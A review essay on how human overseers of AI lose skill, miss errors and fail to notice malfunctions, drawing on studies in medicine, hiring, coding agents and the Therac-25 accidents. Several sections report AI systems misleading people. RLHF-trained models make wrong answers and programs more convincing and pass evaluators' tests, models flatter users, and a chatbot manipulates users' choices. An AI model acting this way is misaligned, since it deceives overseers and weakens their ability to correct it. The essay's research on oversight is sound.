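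Loss of skill is an uncertain explanation for the decline in adenoma detection in the Polish study. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each colon. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had earlier achieved without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but a change in the patients or the pace of work could explain it. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the decline in detection without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

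Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over an average of 27 years. The doctors may instead have changed how they searched. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less without them. That would be a change in habits of attention, which might reverse quickly.

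van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, offer a milder reading. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practice that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the colon's surface. They call this skill reallocation and consider it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities needed when the AI is missing or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and his co-authors described their own study as designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

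*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy evidence therefore points to a risk worth measuring more than to an established effect.

### Remove the approvals or redesign them?

Mitchell and colleagues are more confident that the harm is real, and argue that "Oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, an agent produces more than a person can review, so approvals become routine and the person ends up as out of practice as the operators Bainbridge described. Developers may also train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more of it, and scrutiny will fall further. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it.

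Anthropic concludes from its data that a machine should take over most approvals of individual actions. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to redesign agents around what overseers need to stay alert and competent. They propose that people record their own view before seeing the agent's and, at high-stakes moments, answer questions such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent would finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, instead of interrupting for each command. Employers would add breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI.

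The positions partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also favor limiting what an agent may do without approval and automatically checking anything that needs no human judgment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The positions differ on the rest of the overseer's job. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode falls back to manual approvals. The programmer who then has to approve actions may not have followed the work for hours.

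Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. The experiments on confidence scores give another reason for doubt. Frequent errors and immediate feedback helped people adapt in those experiments, and a programmer approving safe commands gets neither.

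Mitchell and colleagues argue for redesign and list proposals, some of them new, but do not test them on agents. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Research on rare targets also gives mixed support for friction. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which forced delays reduced the shift in bias.

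The cost rule and the prevalence effect both favor showing people fewer requests, a higher share of them dangerous. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 commands are dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automatic check caught 83% of real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, it would stop about 8 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. If the agent sent all 48 to the programmer, one request in six would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, so a careful look would be worthwhile and an objection would be much more likely to be right. The other two dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them.

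## Why can a mismatch stay hidden for so long?

An overseer with a false picture of an AI can leave almost the same records as one with an accurate picture. Suppose two employees of the property company, Ana and Ben, each review the same 1,000 AI-drafted replies, and 10 of the replies contain a wrong date. Each wrongly rejects about 20 of the 990 correct replies. Ana catches 9 of the wrong dates and Ben catches 1.

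| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 2% |
| Replies approved | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Approved replies that are right | 99.9% | 99.1% |

Ben approves nine times as many wrong dates as Ana, yet their approval rates differ by less than a percentage point. Each person's rejections would vary by about 5 from one batch of 1,000 to the next by chance alone, and the gap here is only 8. If Ben had rejected 28 correct replies instead of 20, his approval rate would match Ana's. A manager who rechecked 50 of the replies Ben approved would have about a 62% chance of finding nothing wrong.

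The table includes detection rates only because the example fixes the number of errors in advance. A real company wouldn't know that number, because it relies on Ana and Ben to find the wrong dates.

Ben's own experience misleads him too. He has seen one wrong date in 1,000 replies, so he may well believe that the AI makes only a tenth of the errors it really makes. By the cost rule in the previous section, that belief gives him a reason to check even less, and he will then find even fewer errors.

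### When overseers never learn the right answer

Information from outside the review could correct Ben's estimate. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people learn about an AI without such information. Students answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four of these questions, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

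The table shows how often students switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question. The 123 students in one experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in another did not.

| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
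| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who weren't shown the right answers followed an advisor that had been wrong all four times as readily as one that had never been wrong. Even students who had seen it fail all four times followed it more often than not on the fifth question, perhaps because they felt unsure about that question.

Jones and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 420 students, choosing at random which ones were told the right answers. Each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who talked with the advisor and were told the right answers, 67% gave up their correct answer to that question if the advisor had always been right, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. Among those who talked with the advisor but weren't told the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due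 to chance.

In the second experiment, the students without feedback rated the always-wrong advisor as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they also gave 4.0 to the advisor that was right half the time, and their doubts did not change whose advice they took.

The students' task was hard. The advisor was trying to persuade them, and people in a pilot study got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. An overseer who can check the lease has much more information. Even so, an AI that is always wrong should be much easier to detect than one that is wrong once in 100 outputs.

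*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also gave no feedback and found no learning overall. Much of the research omits feedback too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of human-AI decisions, only 6 of which told participants how their decisions turned out. The paper also concludes that AI explanations help mainly when people can learn to verify the AI's reliability.

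### When the decision determines which outcomes come back

Overseers often get *selective feedback*, meaning feedback on only some of their decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of hiring, where an employer sees how well people do the job only if it hires them. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose an AI that ranks job applicants gives low scores to anyone who has been out of work for a year, although these people would do the job as well as anyone else. The recruiter who oversees it accepts the scores and turns these applicants down. Most of the people the company hires do well, so the recruiter's experience supports the AI. The recruiter never sees how well the rejected applicants would have done, which would have shown that their scores were wrong.

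Selection committees rarely find out about such mistakes, but one medical school did by accident. *Belief in the unstructured interview* describes how a new law in 1979 made a medical school in Houston, Texas, take 50 extra students near the end of its admissions round, all of whom it had already rejected, largely because of impressions from interviews. Through training and a further year of practice, their dropout rate, academic and clinical performance, and honors did not differ meaningfully from those of the students the school had wanted. No AI was involved, but the interviewers had been in the recruiter's position. Without the law, they could have kept trusting their interviews indefinitely.

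Retraining the AI on the company's records would not solve the problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains why. The company wants to know P(*Y* | *X*), the chance that someone with characteristics *X* will do the job well (*Y*). Its records contain outcomes only for people it hired (*D* = 1), so a model trained on them estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the same chance among people a recruiter chose to hire. If the recruiter hired nobody with a gap in employment, the records contain no outcomes for such people.

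Selective feedback hides different mistakes in different jobs. In hiring, it hides the good applicants a company rejected. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a flag may never learn of the mistake if the patient goes to another hospital. An overseer who wrongly distrusts an AI may also never find out, because usually nobody learns how an overruled recommendation would have worked.

### Physicians and a useless label

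Complete feedback does not guarantee that people will learn from it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians enough information to discover that an AI's labels were useless. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly labeled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The patients' chances of recovery did not depend on their labels.

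In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | High-sensitivity label | Low-sensitivity label | Correct rating |
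|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 for both |

The physicians followed the labels when choosing whom to treat, and afterward they believed the drug worked better for the patients they had treated more often. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

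The physicians' own treatment choices probably made the labels look right. At these treatment rates, the average physician in the first experiment would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover and about 14 of the others. This difference seems to confirm the AI's labels unless the physician remembers treating the groups at different rates. Following the labels also did harm, since about 13 patients in the low-sensitivity group went untreated, and about 7 of them did not recover but would have with the drug.

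In the second experiment, about 21 patients in each group would recover, but about 16 of those recoveries would follow treatment in the high-sensitivity group, compared with about 8 in the other group. Physicians had to compare treated with untreated patients to see that the drug did nothing. The average physician left only six or seven patients in the high-sensitivity group untreated, too few for a reliable comparison. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it higher, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

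Chance could explain some individual physicians' ratings. With so few patients, recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups would often differ by 10 or 15 percentage points even though the drug worked equally well in both. But these differences would favor the low-sensitivity group as often as the other, so they cannot explain the gap in the average ratings.

Vinas and colleagues warn against overgeneralizing, because the physicians had no patient histories and could only choose whether to treat. Most doctors also learn to follow validated classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these physicians that the AI was untested. In the first experiment, their treatment decisions did not clearly depend on how reliable they thought the AI was.

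The effect may have little to do with AI. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among the general public, using labels that it did not explicitly attribute to an AI. This hardly matters for an overseer, because any label that guides decisions can affect the evidence about whether that label is correct.

### Errors that the overseer and the AI share

An overseer and an AI can also make the same mistakes. Suppose Ana gets 95% of notice dates right when she works them out from the leases herself, and the AI gets 10 of 1,000 wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she should catch nine or ten of its errors by working out every date. But if all 10 errors are on leases that require "two calendar months" of notice, and both Ana and the AI read that as 60 days, she will get the same wrong dates and catch none. The AI's accuracy and Ana's unassisted accuracy are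 the same in both cases, so they don't predict her detection rate.

Researchers can also miss errors that the tool and the human share. In the Moscow study of head scans, the experts who decided the correct answers had seen both the tool's and the radiologist's results, so they may have been more likely to count a scan as healthy when both had missed a bleed.

An overseer can also pass a mistake on to the AI. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models made more errors when the user's question included a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is London" in a question about the capital of France. In such cases, versions trained to be warmer had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the original models. If Ana asks the AI to confirm that the notice period is 45 days, she may take its agreement as a second opinion when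 it is only repeating what she said.

### Training an AI on people's approval

Human judgment also shapes which errors an AI makes. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a certain kind of error, this training doesn't push the model to avoid it.

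Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a set of tasks and people notice 80 of them. Training removes 70 of the noticeable errors and none of the others, which leaves 30 errors, of which people notice 10. The model has become much more accurate, but the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 33%. This can happen even if the overseers are as careful as before and the model isn't trying to mislead anyone.

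Worse, training could also make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering to judge the answers, and 10 students who could program in Python to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

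The model's accuracy barely changed with training, but evaluators approved more of its output. The detection rates below are 100% minus the paper's false positive rates, and cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Detection rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgments of answers to such questions | 6 points | 59% → 35% |
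| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9 points | 53% → 30% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 14 points | 70% → 52% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so less effort does not explain the drop.

The programming result shows how a training signal can make an overseer's usual checks unreliable. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly judged a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing simple tests as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test that evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, which left evaluators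 more dependent on the tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong.

On the questions, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more believable evidence than the original model did. Some of the original model's invented evidence was nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other.

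Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and questioned whether ordinary training would have this effect. In their ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings never saw the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding correct. When they repeated the training that used chatbot users' preferences, with a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw rewards rise while accuracy fell.

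*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique, includes a reply in which Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic. They argue that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer either.

Both sides could be right about different situations. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so their work does not challenge the finding that trained models fooled people more often. They also reran only one of the three settings, and they do not dispute the general risk. Their result suggests the effect depends on whether those who reward the answers can check them. A company that trained its AI on approvals from employees who never opened the lease would be closer to the original setup than to the corrected one.

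Later work partly supports the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research in which evaluators tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. That flattery was visible, but a milder form might have stayed in use.

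But training for persuasion does not always make errors harder to see. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained longer for persuasion produced fabrications that were easier to detect. The detectors were versions of the model itself, so the result may not carry over to people. The models also became worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on, which would make an AI's checks of its own claims less useful to an overseer.

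### When conditions change: the Therac-25

An overseer's rule can hold in every case they learned it from but fail on a rare kind of case or after an update, as the learned error boundaries did in the assembly-line game. The Therac-25 accidents show how long such a rule can last. The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation therapy machine that ran conventional software rather than AI, but its operators supervised an automatic system much as people now supervise AI. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, among only 11 installed machines.

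The machine often stopped in the middle of a treatment and displayed a short code, such as "malfunction" followed by a number. The operator's manual did not explain the codes. If the machine classed the problem as minor, the operator could press "P" to proceed. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 such interruptions on some days, all for doses that seemed too low. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the messages. She had learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

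In July 1985, a radiation therapy machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a patient's treatment and showed that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, as was standard practice, and the same thing happened. After the fifth stop, the machine required a full reset, and a technician who checked it found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single dose.

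A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first overdose, in March 1986. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it, and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested, so she pressed "P" to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock from the first pulse and was getting up to find help when the second hit him. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day, and the audio link was broken. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

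The operator's rule fitted what she could see. The display showed too little radiation, and in her experience such messages had never meant anything worse than a delay. Her skill also helped to cause the fault. Leveson and Turner explain that the software could miss a correction if the operator made it as quickly as someone does after entering hundreds of prescriptions. The machine then combined settings for X-rays with settings for electrons. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message. The clinic put it back into use, and four days later the same operator, making the same kind of correction, gave another patient a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her to reproduce the fault, but had to practice before he could type fast enough.

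Each clinic could also learn only from its own experience. After the accident in March, AECL told the Tyler physicist that it knew of no overdoses by the machine, although it had known about the one in Hamilton for months. Staff in Yakima, Washington, asked AECL about a patient's strange burns and received two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused them. They considered whether her heating pad had caused the burns instead, and later recorded the cause as unknown.

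The fault already existed in the Therac-20, an earlier machine that shared some of the Therac-25's software. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for it there after the Tyler accidents. His Therac-20 had been blowing fuses whenever a new class of students started to use it. He traced this to the same programming error, which the students set off by editing the settings in unusual ways. Separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error had caused nothing worse than blown fuses. AECL left out some of those protections when it designed the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead.

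## What do overseers do when the AI starts to fail?

The Therac-25's operators continued treatment because a dangerous fault looked to them like the harmless stops they saw every day. How often overseers make this mistake is hard to measure in real workplaces, which rarely record when a failure began. In an experiment, researchers can make an AI fail at set times and see whether the people using it notice.

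### An AI that gets worse at judging heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 48 participants. They were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 more experienced doctors, though the paper calls them all physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI, after reading that the AI had been right 96% of the time in tests.

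The researchers edited the AI's answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, then none. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

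Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Harder sounds don't explain the drop, since participants who answered before seeing the AI's output gave initial answers that stayed about as accurate throughout. Once the AI's accuracy began to fall, participants using it were more accurate than the AI alone but less accurate than people working without it.

The AI was wrong on all of the last ten sounds, and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the participants' detection rate. Random guessing would have given 50%. A participant who realized that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite answer.

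Afterward, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported the decline.

### Doubting oneself instead of the AI

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth sound, their trust in the AI. Both ratings fell by about the same amount on five-point scales, confidence from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. Schlicker and colleagues say that confidence fell faster, based on the participants who answered first. Their confidence in their initial answers was clearly lower by the third set of ten sounds, while their trust was clearly lower only by the fourth. They became less sure of these answers even though the answers were as good as before.

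Some arithmetic shows why a failing AI can have this effect. Suppose a physician working alone gets 75% of heart sounds right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She disagrees with the AI whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements in ten sounds | Share of disagreements where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.7 | 11% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 25% |
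| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

If she believes the advertised figure, she should assume that she is wrong in eight out of nine disagreements. That assumption becomes bad as soon as the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, but at that point she has seen only one or two more disagreements than she expected. By the last ten sounds, the number of disagreements has nearly tripled, which should make her suspicious. But nobody tells her the right answers, so she could still blame harder recordings or tiredness.

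Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a similar interpretation, that the advertised accuracy led participants to question their own judgment. The experiment has other limits. Every participant met the four reliability levels in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, although the steady unassisted accuracy counts against fatigue. In the last set of sounds, the AI was always wrong and the pictures were mismatched, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Participants also had no patient in front of them and no medical history beyond an age group and sex.

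### Wrong advice on mammograms

An earlier experiment with radiologists found a larger effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists each to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. A supposed AI suggested the correct category for the first ten and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

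| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years, gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong. Dratsch said he was surprised that the AI affected them at all.

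The radiologists never read the same mammograms without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have gotten right alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The same review describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

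Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions and then a mix of right and wrong ones, so they also weren't facing an AI that got steadily worse. The study therefore shows how readily people accept individual errors once they have learned to expect good advice, whereas Schlicker's participants could also have noticed a trend.

### Hotline workers and a faulty risk score

Overseers at work sometimes do much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied decisions by child maltreatment hotline workers in Allegheny County, from the launch of their risk-scoring tool in August 2016 to the end of 2017. When the tool looked up a family's history, a software fault sometimes returned zeros in place of the real entries, though most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been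 and compared how workers had treated correct and incorrect ones.

Workers largely made up for scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher true score for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the workers had good reason for concern. Families whose true score put them in the highest-risk group were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed.

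Workers corrected scores that were too high only at the top of the scale, where declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all the families that the tool placed in this group and 57% of those that were there only because of a wrong score, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags. Kawakami and colleagues' conclusion from this analysis therefore holds mainly for errors that understated the risk.

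Part of this difference may be because workers can more easily notice a score that is too low than one that is too high. A worker who finds three earlier reports in a file has a clear reason to distrust a low score, but the evidence against a score that is too high is something missing from the file. Workers may also have thought it safer to investigate a family unnecessarily than to leave a child in danger. The data cannot separate these explanations.

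De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several things that probably helped the workers:

- They heard the caller's account, which the tool never used.
- They could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not.
- They had time to read those records.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.
- They could override the tool.

The people judging heart sounds also had time, since they could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they were free to reject the AI's answer. But they lacked a second source of information, since they had only the recording, a picture of it, and a few details about the patient. Many also had little experience, and nearly half reported no professional experience.

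The hotline workers may never have noticed that the tool was broken. A worker who hears that a child has been left alone all weekend will order an investigation whether the score is 6 or 16, and so can protect the child without having any opinion about the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the values behind each score, but that they might also have trusted this display and stopped reading the original records.

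### Answering before the AI does

If people follow an AI because they see its answer before they have thought about the problem, making them think first might help. Designers call this *cognitive forcing*. The best-known evidence for it comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 online workers looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a similar-tasting replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

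Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give an answer before seeing it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and named the right ingredient 8% of the time. People with a forcing design followed it 48% of the time and named the right ingredient 27% of the time.

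That is a real improvement, but people without any AI named the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases. Forcing also didn't raise accuracy across all the questions (57% with it, 56% without). The averages imply that people with a forcing design did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%), so some of the gain in detection may have come from people being more willing to object whether or not the AI was right.

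Participants tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it on cases the AI got wrong. As with the radiologists' explanation formats, preference was a poor guide to which designs worked.

Schlicker and colleagues expected the same benefit among people judging heart sounds but did not find it. On the last ten sounds, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The overall pattern across the four levels of reliability differed significantly between the groups. But each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the gap on the last ten sounds is only about 1.75 standard errors and could be due to chance. This is good evidence that answering first didn't help much here, but weak evidence that it did harm.

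One possible reason for the difference is that the AI's mistakes with the meals were easy to see. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognized, and the AI's errors came from leaving out the one with the most carbohydrates. Someone who had already spotted the rice in the photo could see that it was missing from the list. The heart-sound AI showed only "normal" or "abnormal", so a participant who had answered "normal" and then saw "abnormal" learned that the AI disagreed but got no information to help decide which answer was right.

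When overseers answer first, their answer can also bias the AI's opinion. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its own diagnoses with theirs. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians using ordinary references (75%). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

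In a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The model had apparently anchored on what the clinician wrote. A clinician may take this agreement as confirmation, as Ana might with the notice period. Because the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the trial doesn't test whether answering first helps people catch a failing AI.

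### Warnings at the right moment

Unlike forcing alone, a warning can give overseers new information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light based on the average rating from three other language models.

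Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. All of them had received AI training, but training alone does not seem to be enough. In an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course still reasoned less accurately when the AI's advice contained errors.

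The traffic light is closer to a second opinion than to a nudge, the researchers' term for their signals. It works only as well as the three models behind it. If those models make the same error as ChatGPT, physicians will see a reassuring light when the advice is wrong. They would also have to learn what each color means, as with any other confidence display, and six cases are too few to show how they would respond to the light after a year. Because everyone in the group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, the trial cannot show which one helped.

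*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings with and without forcing. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer some of their choices, for example through flattery or by favoring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn the user when it detected manipulation.

Without a warning, people followed the steered recommendations 72% of the time. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. When users also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, which was not significantly different from either. The same paper cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

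The chatbot experiment also measured whether participants recognized errors, separately from whether they resisted them. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, and 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The timely warnings improved people's decisions without making them flag more messages. On the hotline, too, decisions improved although people reported little or nothing wrong with the system.

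### What makes a failure easier to notice

**Independent information** has the best support. The hotline workers could hear the call and read the real records, and Qazi's physicians had ratings from other models. The information has to come from a source the failure doesn't affect. If a fault corrupted the county's own records instead of the tool's copy, a worker who opened the file would see the same zeros the tool used.

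**Sudden** failures should also be easier to notice than gradual ones, although none of these experiments compared the two. Suppose Ana carefully checks 100 of the AI's replies every month and finds nearly all the wrong dates. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 13% overnight, she will find about 13 errors in the next month instead of one. If it rises by one percentage point each month for a year, every month will look much like the one before, and by the end she may consider 13 errors normal.

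Even a sudden failure can do a lot of damage before people adjust. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. After 20 rounds, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% for one group. The share of good final moves in that group fell from 70% to 21% over the next five rounds, then recovered to 33% over the following five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice had not become clearly worse, so the damage came from following it. Only about 8% of the group regained at least 90% of their earlier performance within those ten rounds.

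People are better at reporting a decline if someone asks. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants rated how a system's accuracy had changed. Compared with participants whose system had stayed the same, those whose system had become less accurate gave ratings about half a standard deviation lower, and those whose system had improved gave ratings 1.4 standard deviations higher, so improvement was easier to see than decline. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people's trust did not track changes in the automation's reliability, even though they received immediate feedback on their performance.

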